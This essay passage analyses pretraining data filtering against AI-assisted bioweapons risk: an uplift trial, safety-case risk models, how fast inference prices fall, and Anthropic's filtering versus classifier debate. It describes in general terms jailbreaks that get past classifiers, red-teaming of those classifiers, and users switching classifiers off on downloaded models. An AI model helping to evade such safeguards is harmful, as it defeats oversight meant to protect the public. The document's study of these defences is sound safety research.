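All of this assumes that a lack of knowledge is what stops people from doing the harm they intend. The best evidence on how far that is true comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless, of a kind researchers use to carry genes into cells.

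The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. A random half could use the internet but not AI tools. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology content.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, which 68.8% of people managed with them and 55.3% without. That difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, although people with models succeeded about six days earlier.

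Because so few people finished, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical analysis they hadn't planned in advance. They estimated that AI models multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI models also got further through the procedures, doing better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also tested mid-2025 models, which newer ones have since surpassed, and users who had received four hours of training in using them. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

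The models in the trial weren't filtered, so the result sets a rough ceiling on what a perfect filter could have achieved. If a model raises the success rate by a factor of 1.42, removing all of its help prevents about 30% of successes among the people who use it (1 − 1/1.42). That share rises to 62% at the top of the interval, a factor of 2.62, and falls to zero at the bottom. About 94% of participants failed in both groups, which suggests that a lack of information was not their main problem. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

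A filter can greatly reduce the chance of a successful attack even though knowledge is only one stage. Suppose a plan needs knowledge, materials and laboratory work, and an attacker has a 90% chance of getting the knowledge, 20% of getting the materials and 5% of doing the laboratory work. The plan succeeds 0.9% of the time. If a filter cuts the chance of getting the knowledge to 9%, the plan succeeds 0.09% of the time, a tenfold reduction however hard the other stages are. If better tools later raised the chance of doing the laboratory work to 50%, the filter would cut the success rate from 9% to 0.9%, preventing ten times as many successes as before.

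The tenfold cut depends on the attacker having no other source. In the trial, the internet was such a source, and people who had only the internet did about as well as the others.

### Putting numbers on partial safeguards

Developers who want to release a risky model may write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. The developer argues either that the model isn't capable of the harm, or that it is capable but added safeguards keep the risk low. A developer who relies on a filter to make hazardous knowledge expensive to derive is closer to the second kind, and needs a way to estimate the risk from the cost of deriving it.

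For hosted models, Clymer and colleagues measure a barrier by the time it adds. Experts estimate how long novices would be willing to work on an attempt and their chance of success after each amount of time, with and without the model. The developer then pays a team to get harmful requests past the safeguards and records how long it takes. That extra time shifts the curve of success over time to the right, because users need longer to make the same progress. The annual risk is the number of attempts per year, times the damage per success, times the chance of success averaged over how long different novices would keep trying. The model's uplift is this risk minus the risk without the model.

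A filter can go into the same calculation if the extra time is the time spent on derivation. In this invented example, a filter adds two months of work:

| Time a person will invest | Share of people | Success with no model | With an unfiltered model | With a filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| 12 months | 10% | 5% | 20% | 17% |
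| Average | | 0.8% | 4.1% | 2.0% |

Someone willing to spend three months gets as far with the filtered model as they would have in one month with the unfiltered one. The filter cuts the model's uplift by 64%, from 3.3 percentage points to 1.2. The most patient tenth of people are barely affected, and they account for 85% of the remaining successes. The objection about capable attackers therefore also applies to patient people, who use time instead of money.

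Clymer and colleagues also ask how quickly a developer has to react if a safeguard suddenly fails, for example because someone publishes a trick that gets past it. In their simulation, which uses example numbers, the risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level because novices need time to make use of the trick, so a developer who can respond within one month is fast enough. For a filter, the equivalent failure would be someone publishing the derived answer. The developer of a hosted model could then restrict access or add other safeguards, but the developer of an open-weight model couldn't recall copies already downloaded.

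They call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They say some of its assumptions are false, but that developers can make them all conservative. One assumption is that the AI model affects risk only by saving time. The method suits slow plans better than harms that take a few requests and a few days, because a response that takes a month would come too late.

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the median specialist put the baseline chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies then also kept their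 models' weights closed and protected the models against jailbreaks, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

On these figures, imperfect safeguards remove about 89% of the added risk. But the specialists were judging the combination of closed weights, jailbreak protection and screening. They weren't asked about filtering, and the first two safeguards wouldn't apply to an open-weight model.

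In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the trial's result beforehand. The median prediction was that 27% of the people with AI models would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Virologists were the least accurate, predicting 40%. After learning the result, the respondents lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

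Parry and colleagues also asked people to estimate outbreak risk if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI models and 5% without. The median estimate rose to 0.7%, so a fivefold gain in laboratory success only about doubled the estimated risk. Part of the reason may be that the question covered accidental outbreaks, which a filter does nothing to prevent. The gain also concerned only some of the steps an attacker would have to complete.

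These estimates are opinions about a rare event. Before the result, the middle half of respondents' estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The estimates are more useful for comparing scenarios than for measuring the risk.

### Friction along the whole path

If knowledge is one stage among several, a developer's filter is also just one of the obstacles. Guerra argued in the RAND interview that getting information out of a model is a small step on a long path, and that there has to be friction along the whole path because people may get around any single safeguard. Her team's strategy against a pandemic-scale attack has four layers: controlling access to information, keeping the necessary materials from the wrong people, detecting misuse early, and responding to an attack and identifying who was behind it fast enough to discourage anyone from trying.

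An attacker needs only the easiest route to a model's missing knowledge, but has to get through every layer of defence on that route. In their manual, Aragon and colleagues recommend both defence in depth, meaning several layers, and balanced protection, meaning roughly equal strength on every path an intruder could take.

Layers of defense stop fewer attackers than they would if the chances of getting through each were independent, because the same people tend to be good at getting through all of them. If 36% of attackers get through each of four independent layers, only 1.7% get through all four. Suppose instead that nine in ten attackers are novices with a 30% chance at each layer, and one in ten is skilled and has a 90% chance. The average at each layer is still 36%, but 7.3% of attackers now get through all four, and about nine in ten of those are skilled.

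A filter and a screening rule for DNA orders might therefore stop most of the same novices and let through most of the same experts. Each further layer that depends on the attacker's lack of skill adds less protection. Guerra thinks that model safeguards might stop a lone attacker but won't slow down a state with a sophisticated weapons programme. Against a state, she expects more from early detection and from quickly identifying who was responsible, because those can deter an attacker who could get past every other obstacle.

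## How long does the barrier last as inference gets cheaper?

Inference gets cheaper every year, so more people can afford to derive what a filter removed. A filter that puts a piece of hazardous knowledge beyond most people's budgets today may do so for only a few years. How long the barrier lasts depends on the cost of the derivation relative to the attacker's budget, how fast that cost falls, and how much of it is compute.

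### The duration formula

Suppose a derivation costs M times what an attacker can spend, and its price falls by a factor of r every year. After t years, the price is M / rᵗ times the budget. The attacker can pay once this ratio reaches 1, which happens when rᵗ = M. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

t = ln M / ln r.

In the earlier invented example, deriving a missing algorithm cost $2,000. For an attacker with $20, M is 100. If prices fall tenfold a year, the derivation costs $200 after one year and $20 after two, so the barrier lasts two years. It lasts 2.9 years if prices fall 5-fold a year, 1.2 years if they fall 50-fold and 0.9 years if they fall 200-fold.

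Unlike M, the cost multiplier doesn't depend on the attacker's budget, but the formula can convert it into a delay too. The multiplier in the example was about 18,000, so if prices fall tenfold a year, it takes 4.3 years for the filtered model to become as cheap to use as the unfiltered one is now.

The barrier's duration grows with the logarithm of M, the factor by which filtering raises the cost of a derivation, so a much stronger filter adds only a little time. If prices fall tenfold a year, making a derivation ten times more expensive adds one year, whether M was 10 or 10,000 to begin with. At that rate, a developer who misjudges M by a factor of two misestimates the duration by less than four months. Errors in r, the factor by which prices fall each year, can matter more. A barrier that lasts 2.9 years at r = 5 lasts only about 1.2 years at r = 50.

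The barrier also weakens gradually, because attackers have different budgets. In the earlier example, a hundredfold price increase left 10 of 1,000 would-be attackers able to pay. If prices fall tenfold a year, 100 could pay after one year and all 1,000 after two.

### How fast prices have fallen

Estimates of r run from less than 2 to several hundred, mostly because researchers have measured different prices.

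In early 2025, Epoch AI tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that could reach a given score on a benchmark. Matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Phi 4, a small model, could beat that score for 12 cents. Across six benchmarks and many scores, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The median was 200-fold in data since January 2024 alone, though Epoch was less sure that the fastest declines would continue.

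The price comparison leaves out reasoning models because they write so many more tokens than other models that comparing them on price per token would be misleading. But someone trying to derive the filtered knowledge would use a reasoning model.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measures the cost of completing whole tasks. It reports that the cost of reaching a given level of benchmark performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year, with better algorithms accounting for about threefold a year. Meanwhile, the cost of running the newest models rose 3- to 18-fold a year. An attacker who waits can therefore buy today's abilities for less, but using the best models available is getting more expensive.

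Gundlach and colleagues also cite figures from Erol and colleagues for the expected cost of a correct answer, the closest measure to the cost of a derivation. The expected cost fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2 a year on another.

The most recent estimate of this kind comes from *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026), a study for Epoch AI of the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter from 2023, or 13-fold a year. A summary of the study, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which in January 2025 could score 75% on the science questions for about 30 cents each. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004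 a question, which *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) calculates as a 725-fold fall.

Two studies of list prices found much slower declines. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined 21,024 posted prices with benchmark scores and estimated that the price of a token at a fixed level of ability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Other reasonable calculations gave declines of 29% to 59%.

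The first version of Zhu's paper, from August 2026, also included a result on the price per completed task. Zhu withdrew that result in November because the data were not enough to tell whether the price had risen or fallen. The number of tokens each model used per task came from a single measurement in summer 2026, which Zhu had applied to every earlier month.

The table shows how long a barrier of M = 100 would last at each rate.

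| Estimate | What it tracks | Fall per year | Duration in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data since January 2024 | Price per token, cheapest model at a fixed score | 200-fold | 0.9 |
| Epoch AI, all data | Price per token, cheapest model at a fixed score | 50-fold | 1.2 |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cost per question, cheapest way to a fixed score | 13-fold | 1.8 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of reaching a fixed score | 5- to 10-fold | 2.0 to 2.9 |
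| Du | Price per token, by tier of model | 1.6- to 1.9-fold | 7.3 to 10.3 |
| Zhu | List price per token, adjusted for ability | 1.7-fold | 9.0 |

### Which rate fits a derivation

An attacker wants an answer, however many tokens it takes, and can use the cheapest model that will produce it. The best measure for a derivation is therefore the cost of completing a task at a fixed level of performance. This measure suggests that costs fall 5- to 13-fold a year and that the barrier would last roughly two to three years. Zhu's index is better suited to a statistical agency because it covers the whole market, including many models an attacker would ignore.

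The benchmark figures may still overstate how fast derivations get cheaper. Developers sometimes train models on benchmark questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes the models look better than they are. Zhu found signs consistent with this in six of the nine benchmarks that could be tested for it. In the simplest version of the calculation, dropping those six cut the estimated price decline from 59% a year to 32%. A model gets no boost of this kind on a filtered subject, because the developer has removed the text that would have helped. The science benchmark is also multiple choice, so a model can score points by ruling out bad options, but a derivation doesn't come with a list of options.

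How fast the cost falls also depends on how new the ability is. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, Emberson and Roodman found that the cost of a new record score falls by about 66% a quarter at first (75-fold a year), but by only 32% a quarter after two years (4.7-fold a year). If the slowdown between those rates is steady, a hundredfold barrier lasts about 1.4 years when only the best current model can do the derivation, and about three years when a two-year-old model can already do it. A filter that makes a derivation so hard that only the best models can do it may therefore make it very expensive, but at the stage when prices fall fastest.

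Nearly all of this decline comes from people switching to newer models. Zhu found that the price of any one model fell by only about 7% a year, and that the rest came in jumps when new models appeared. Two months in 2025 accounted for half of the decline, and there was no measurable decline from January to July 2026. An attacker's costs would probably also fall in jumps, which makes it hard to predict when a barrier will stop working.

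Using r = 13 assumes that newer models are filtered as well as the old one. If a comparable unfiltered model is released, the barrier ends that day, whatever the formula gives. If the attacker had to keep using the old model, its running cost would fall mainly with the price of computing. Roodman and Bye estimate that AI has become cheaper six times faster than computing has. At one-sixth the compound rate, a hundredfold barrier would last about eleven years.

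### Costs that inference doesn't lower

Cheaper tokens reduce only part of the expected cost of a derivation. In the earlier example of a medicine's best storage temperature, laboratory tests made up $500,000 of the $502,000 expected cost. If compute gets ten times cheaper, the total falls only to $500,200. If a better model instead doubles the success rate from 1% to 2%, the total falls from $502,000 to $251,000.

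For an attacker with $50,000, M is about 10, and the duration formula with r = 13 gives a barrier lasting 0.9 years. But cheaper tokens alone would never bring the cost within that budget. If better models doubled the success rate every year, the cost would reach about $50,000 after 3.3 years, though it could never fall below the $5,000 price of a single test. The formula therefore works only if r is the rate at which the total cost falls, and that rate may be far lower than 13 for anything that needs laboratory work.

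Laboratory costs fall too, but more slowly. According to Roodman and Bye, AI has become cheaper four times faster than DNA sequencing, one of the best-known examples of a technology getting cheaper.

Cheaper inference can also reduce the number of tests. Suppose a model screens the answers before the user tests any, and it accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones. To find the right temperature, the user needs 100 answers on average, which cost $2,000, and about six tests, which cost $30,000. If the screening costs almost nothing, the total is about $32,000 instead of $502,000. This would work only if the model can recognise a good answer on a subject it hasn't read about. Filtering should make that harder, but nobody has measured by how much.

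### When a better model makes derivation possible

A new model may also succeed at a derivation that earlier ones could never complete. Epoch AI has pointed out that more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, can let it do things that no amount of inference could achieve before. This is largely because the model learns to use longer reasoning well. In the reinvention experiment, the small models never recovered nine of the 20 algorithms without hints. For a derivation like that, M is effectively infinite until a good enough model exists, and the formula can't predict when that will be.

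Once a model can do a task, using it may already be cheap. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared the cost of leading models with the cost of human labour on tasks at the models' time horizons. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with a 50% success rate. At that length, models cost about 3% as much as a person, and this share hasn't risen as the tasks have become longer. Compute bills have gone up because models are taking on longer tasks.

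Suppose a derivation would take a specialist 500 hours at $100 an hour, or $50,000. At 3% of that cost, the first model that could complete it half the time would cost about $1,500 per attempt. That is already within the $30,000 budget of the novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case. The estimate may be too low for a filtered subject, because the model would lack a specialist's background. Still, for long derivations, the arrival of a capable model may matter more than any later fall in price.

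### How quickly abilities spread

An attacker who wants to avoid monitoring also needs a good enough model to run at home, but the wait for one is short. According to Epoch AI, models that run on a consumer graphics card lagged the best models by a year or less in 2025. O'Brien and colleagues estimate a similar lag for open-weight models in general.

If every developer filters, this attacker has to wait until a capable open-weight model is available and the price is affordable, whichever comes later. Suppose the lag is one year and prices fall 13-fold a year. When M is 100, the price takes 1.8 years to fall far enough, so the filter adds about ten months to the lag. When M is 5, the price falls far enough in about seven months, before the model is available, so the filter adds nothing. If one open-weight developer doesn't filter, the wait is one year in both cases.

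The attacker may also have to pay more for privacy. Tabarrok thinks open models are less of a threat than they appear, because the leading models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance. He seems to mean the commercial threat, but if the cheapest capable model is hosted, an attacker who avoids hosted models pays more for every attempt.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes a similar pattern in the cost of training models. As training gets more efficient, more people can afford to reach a given level of performance, which the paper calls the access effect. But the companies with the most compute can use the same gains to reach higher performance, which it calls the performance effect. These companies therefore tend to reach a dangerous ability first, and others follow.

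If a leading company tests whether models can derive the filtered knowledge, it could find out that they can before most attackers are able to try. But the progress that makes the derivation possible also gives attackers better reasoners, and a filter doesn't slow that progress.

### Why a filter is harder to adjust than an encryption key

Designers of encryption have dealt with falling computing costs for decades. An attacker who can't find a flaw in the method has to try every possible key to read a message. Each bit added to the key doubles the number of possible keys, which doubles the attacker's work but hardly affects the user.

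Designers of cryptographic systems can choose a key length to last until a given year. *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (Lenstra and Verheul, 2001) based its guidelines on explicit assumptions, including how fast computing power would grow. *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (Giry and Bulens, 2020) turned Lenstra and Verheul's equations into an online calculator that gives the key length needed to protect a system until a chosen year. Official bodies also attach dates to their recommendations. Giry's companion table lists a minimum of 112 bits until 2030 from NIST, the American standards agency, and 128 bits over the same period from its French counterpart, ANSSI.

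The 16 extra bits make the attacker's search 65,536 times longer. If the price of computing halves every 18 months, then by the duration formula each bit adds 18 months of protection, and the 16 bits add 24 years.

A developer can't adjust a filter the way one can lengthen an encryption key, because nobody knows how much more a derivation costs when another 1% of documents is missing. Removing more and more documents would also eventually remove general science that legitimate users need. Unlike a longer key, which hinders only attackers, a filter takes the knowledge away from everyone who uses the model.

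Someone can record an encrypted message today and keep it until computers are fast enough to break it. The sender can't lengthen the key afterwards, so designers choose a key that will outlast the secret. Developers of open-weight models face the same problem because they can't change copies that people have already downloaded. A filter's protection is strongest on the day of release, and every cheaper chip or better fine-tuning method weakens it. The developer has to choose a filter that will be good enough for as long as people keep the model, but can't calculate how long that filter will last.

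The developer of a hosted model can replace it with one trained on more strictly filtered data. But the replacement will probably also be better at reasoning, which again lowers the cost of deriving the removed knowledge.

### What the extra time can buy

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that society should plan for dangerous AI abilities to spread. She considers it unrealistic and potentially authoritarian for governments to try to keep the most capable models out of the wrong hands, which others propose because AI may soon make it easier to hack infrastructure or build biological weapons. She would rather make good use of "adaptation buffers", which The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Helen Toner* defines as the time between the first demonstration of an ability and the point when it is widely accessible.

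Scholars writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute make the related point that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation. Nonproliferation was enforceable to some degree only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI models have no comparable bottleneck, because copying them costs almost nothing.

Filtering fits Toner's strategy fairly well because it can lengthen the buffer without anyone policing users. But other developers have to filter too, and getting them to agree may take some of the coordination she doubts is realistic.

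Her critics worry about what happens if the buffer is too short. One reader replied that exponential technological progress doesn't mean society has to adapt exponentially, and asked why governments shouldn't slow development if they can coordinate. Another commenter, discussing a similar argument for resilience, thought some adaptation periods could be very challenging and temporary restrictions might be necessary soon. Filtering could give society some of the time it needs to adapt.

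Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe adaptation as reducing the harm expected once an ability has spread to a given extent. For biological threats, it could include:

- Vaccines. In 2020, companies needed about eleven months to go from the published genetic sequence of the new coronavirus to the first authorised vaccines. They could start only once they knew what the virus was, and a filter's delay doesn't tell anyone which virus to prepare for.
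- Screening of DNA orders. This would obstruct someone who already has the knowledge, so it would stay useful after the filter's barrier had gone.
- Detection. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) proposes AI systems that learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it, including malicious DNA designs.

Cheaper inference also helps defenders. In the earlier example, a monitor produced a thousand false alarms a day for staff to review. A developer who couldn't afford to have a strong model check each alarm this year might easily afford it next year, because the cost of checking would fall along with the cost of the attacker's attempts.

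The value of the delay depends on when a defence will be ready. Suppose the yearly risk of disaster is constant from the time people can afford a derivation until a defence is in place, and a filter delays the start of that period by 1.8 years. If a defence is already under development and will take two years, the filter shortens the dangerous period from two years to about ten weeks and removes 90% of the risk. If the defence will take ten years, the filter removes 18% of the risk. If nobody is building a defence, the filter only postpones the danger.

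The delay is also less useful if nobody notices when it starts or ends. A company that never tests whether its filtered model can derive the missing knowledge won't know when the barrier has failed, and other people won't know either if the first person to succeed keeps quiet.

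## Is the added cost worth what filtering takes from legitimate users?

A filter that delays attackers for a few years also makes the model less useful to students, doctors and scientists for as long as they use it. The size of that loss depends mainly on how much of the surrounding science the developer removes.

In the earlier example of the quadratic formula, a narrow filter removes only the pages that state the formula, so a model that knows algebra can still derive it in a few lines. A broader filter also removes the pages on completing the square. This makes the derivation longer and more likely to fail, but the model also loses a technique that students use for circles and integrals. Removing all of algebra would make the formula very hard to derive, but it would also make the model useless for mathematics.

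A filter that costs attackers more doesn't have to cost legitimate users more. Suppose a narrow filter makes a derivation cost $2,000. A broad one makes it cost $20,000, but spoils the answers to 1% of the million biology questions that legitimate users ask each day. If each spoiled answer wastes $5 of a user's time, the broad filter costs users about $18 million a year. With prices falling 13-fold a year, the tenfold higher cost delays attackers by about 11 months. That delay might be worth the cost to users if it prevents a pandemic, but not if attackers can find the same knowledge with a search engine.

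### What a narrow filter did at Anthropic

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's attempt to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data while keeping ordinary science. The researchers built six kinds of classifier and compared them on harmless and harmful documents written by a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions, did best, with an F1 score of 0.96 (a measure that counts both misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect). Running it over all the training text would have cost too much, so they used a much smaller model, fine-tuned for the job, that scored 0.94.

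They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered text, with the same number of examples in each. They tested hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. At the threshold they chose, filtering lowered the score from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on general knowledge, ordinary chemistry and biology, mathematics, code and prose didn't fall significantly. At stricter thresholds, the chemistry and biology scores fell first.

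However, the unfiltered model had little knowledge for filtering to remove. Assuming each model recalled some answers and guessed the rest, the unfiltered model recalled about 12% of them and the filtered model about 8%. The test also asked for an immediate answer, so it measured recall and can't show how many attempts a derivation would take. Chen and colleagues left for future work how much an attacker could regain by fine-tuning or by putting information in the prompt.

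One of their results shows how hard it is to target a filter. When they added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second check on what the small classifier had flagged, the resulting filter slightly raised the score on hazardous questions, even though Sonnet had done best in their earlier comparison of classifiers. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents they used for that comparison.

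### Why Anthropic preferred classifiers

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, explained on X in early 2026 why the company hadn't adopted filtering as its main defence against chemical and biological weapons. He began with the appeal of filtering, which is that if a model doesn't know a dangerous subject, nobody has to worry about jailbreaks or stolen weights.

But he wrote that removing only very specific information had relatively small effects on what models could do in these areas. Broader filtering gave mixed results. More research might have improved them, but he thought that would probably have required removing so much biology and chemistry that models became much less useful for science. He also expected the problem to get worse as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic had also tried filtering that kind of data, and he said it didn't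 give enough assurance.

Jerry Wei preferred Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers to filtering. These are separate models that screen conversations against written rules about what is allowed. They run while the main model answers and can stop it partway through, according to a passage quoted on software developer Willison's weblog. Wei argued that developers can adapt them to new threats and update them against new jailbreaks. He left open whether filtering might suit subjects with few legitimate uses, such as papers on how developers control AI systems.

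His account sounds less favourable than the August 2025 study, and one reader asked what had changed. Possibly nothing had, because the same result can be described as a one-third cut in accuracy above guessing or as a cut of 2.9 percentage points. Whether that is small depends on what the developer wanted. According to another participant in the discussion, Anthropic had filtered some of this material out of Claude Opus 4's training data, hoping to bring the model below the level of risk at which the company requires stricter safeguards, but couldn't conclude that it had succeeded. A filter can fail that test and still make answers harder to derive, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have measured how much harder.

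### O'Brien's reply

Kyle O'Brien welcomed the account but thought it left out too much for anyone to change their mind about filtering. He asked whether Anthropic had used a simple list of banned words or several stages of checks, and how far performance on neighbouring subjects had fallen. He also asked whether the tests resembled textbook questions or practical tasks designed by experts, and whether the company had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

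His most specific suggestion was to replace the discarded documents with extra general biology, which he wrote had prevented most of the harm to harmless knowledge in his own project. His team's 7-billion-parameter model scored only slightly above chance on WMDP without losing much on ordinary biology questions. He took this as a sign that a model could keep a college-level understanding of biology while losing dangerous abilities, though he acknowledged the limits of multiple-choice tests.

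He also questioned whether one model has to serve everybody. A developer could pretrain on filtered data and then make two versions. The general version, for more than 99% of users, might be useful up to about the first year of a PhD. The other would be trained further on the removed data, and only registered users, such as biologists, could use it. On a service with 50 million users, that second group could still be as many as half a million people.

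O'Brien thought the trade-off was open to reasonable debate for hosted models, which have other safeguards. He argued that developers of open-weight models still need ways to prevent a model from acquiring the ability at all.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

The two results may not conflict. O'Brien's team discarded about one document in twelve for most of pretraining, which isn't narrow, and then made up for the loss with other biology text. Anthropic hasn't published what share of its data its filter removed. A comparison at the same model size, with the same share removed and with replacement, would settle much of the question of how large the effect is. One participant in the discussion estimated that training a 6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens would cost about $20,000, which a large company could easily afford.

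The harm to science can also be measured, but the published tests don't cover the research-level work that Jerry Wei worries about. A model can keep its score on college biology questions and still be worse at helping a researcher design an experiment. Neither Anthropic nor O'Brien has reported testing a filtered model on that kind of task.

Jerry Wei's point about tools is partly a forecast, but evidence supports it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract.

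The remaining disagreement is about which threat to guard against. Putting classifiers first is reasonable if the worry is a jailbroken hosted model, but not if it is a downloaded model, because whoever runs it can switch the classifier off. Similarly, O'Brien's two-version plan works well if the danger comes from the general public and only a small group of scientists needs the knowledge, but if the likely attacker is a scientist who would pass the vetting, the plan gives that person the fuller model.

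### How well related data stands in for what was removed

Jerry Wei claims that narrow filters achieve little, which implies that a model can fill a small gap in its training data from the surrounding text. The clearest figures come from filtering that left a fairly large gap.

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on data that left out the programming language Rust. Still, 17.6% of its attempts at Rust code compiled, meaning they followed the language's rules well enough to run, compared with 44.7% for an unfiltered model. A user would therefore need about 5.7 attempts on average to get a program that compiles, instead of 2.2. Removing the entire language multiplied the number of attempts by only about 2.5, probably because other languages teach most of the same skills. The multiplier could be larger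 for correct programs, since a program that compiles may still do the wrong thing. After another 500 million tokens of ordinary unfiltered text, not selected for Rust, the rates were 37.4% for the filtered model and 41.1% for the unfiltered one.

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) compares an unlearning method with models retrained without individual Wikipedia articles. In its test, a model gets a fact right if it assigns the correct answer a higher probability than plausible wrong ones. The retrained models still got some facts from the missing articles right, which they could infer from shared knowledge or from the most similar remaining article.

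The evidence from protein models is mixed. As described earlier, data on one viral family was a poor substitute for data on another. But when Maiwald and colleagues removed 42 times as many sequences from the training data of a 650-million-parameter model, the damage to predictions on viral proteins grew only about 1.6-fold, so filtering more broadly brought sharply diminishing returns. Predictions on other proteins barely suffered, so a broad filter seems to take little from researchers who don't study viruses, but it would take more from a vaccine researcher who does.

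Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) compared a narrow and a broad filter on English Wikipedia in *Beyond Data Filtering*, using models with 254 million parameters. The narrow filter removed articles that an automatic labelling service had classed as biology. The broad filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The narrow filter made the model somewhat worse at those neighbouring subjects, and the broad filter made it worse still. The broad filter removed more biology, but an attacker would have needed only 8% more fine-tuning data to undo it than to undo the narrow one (92 million tokens instead of 85 million).

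Models can still learn some of what a narrow filter is meant to remove, but this happens less with arbitrary facts than with skills that many documents teach. If hazardous knowledge consists mostly of rare facts, a narrow filter could make it far harder to derive without much harm to science. Nobody has published a measurement of how much of it is rare facts and how much is widely taught skills.

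Labelling mistakes increase what filtering takes from legitimate users. Shilov and colleagues note that the hazardous-biology classifier in O'Brien's project caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A developer who used it alone would discard about 1.3 harmless documents for every hazardous one.

### What classifiers cost

Classifiers also burden legitimate users by sometimes blocking harmless questions. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that classifiers and refusal training are hard to make robust without making the model worse at harmless requests. But a developer can lift a block for a vetted scientist in minutes, while restoring filtered knowledge takes further training.

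A jailbreak that gets past a classifier exposes everything the model knows, but if the model is filtered, the attacker has to keep the jailbreak working through a long derivation, and the classifier could stop it at any step. One participant in the 2026 discussion argued that filtering is redundant, because a developer needs good monitoring anyway to stop a filtered model from looking things up. That is right if the monitoring almost never fails. In a two-month exercise, Anthropic had outsiders try to break a prototype of its classifiers, and counted a jailbreak as universal only if it drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, though an attacker may need only one answer.

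In a similar exchange under the announcement of a new training method by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, a reader asked whether removing knowledge remains useful once models can derive it again. The reply was that a user who puts material on the missing subject in the prompt has to pay for the model to read perhaps millions of tokens, which the developer of a hosted model can see.

Companies have reached different conclusions. Fortune reported that OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters when it prepared its open-weight model. GPT-4o is a hosted model, so OpenAI evidently thought the filters worth having alongside its other safeguards.

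### Keeping the knowledge in a removable part

A developer would ideally charge attackers the full price of a derivation and charge scientists nothing. Shilov and colleagues' method comes closer to this than a filter does, by training the model on the hazardous text but confining what it learns to a small part of the network:

1. The developer labels as much of the hazardous text as possible and reserves a small share of the parameters for it.
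2. When the model trains on labelled hazardous text, only the reserved parameters change.
3. When it trains on text known to be harmless, the reserved parameters are off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
4. Unlabelled text can change everything.
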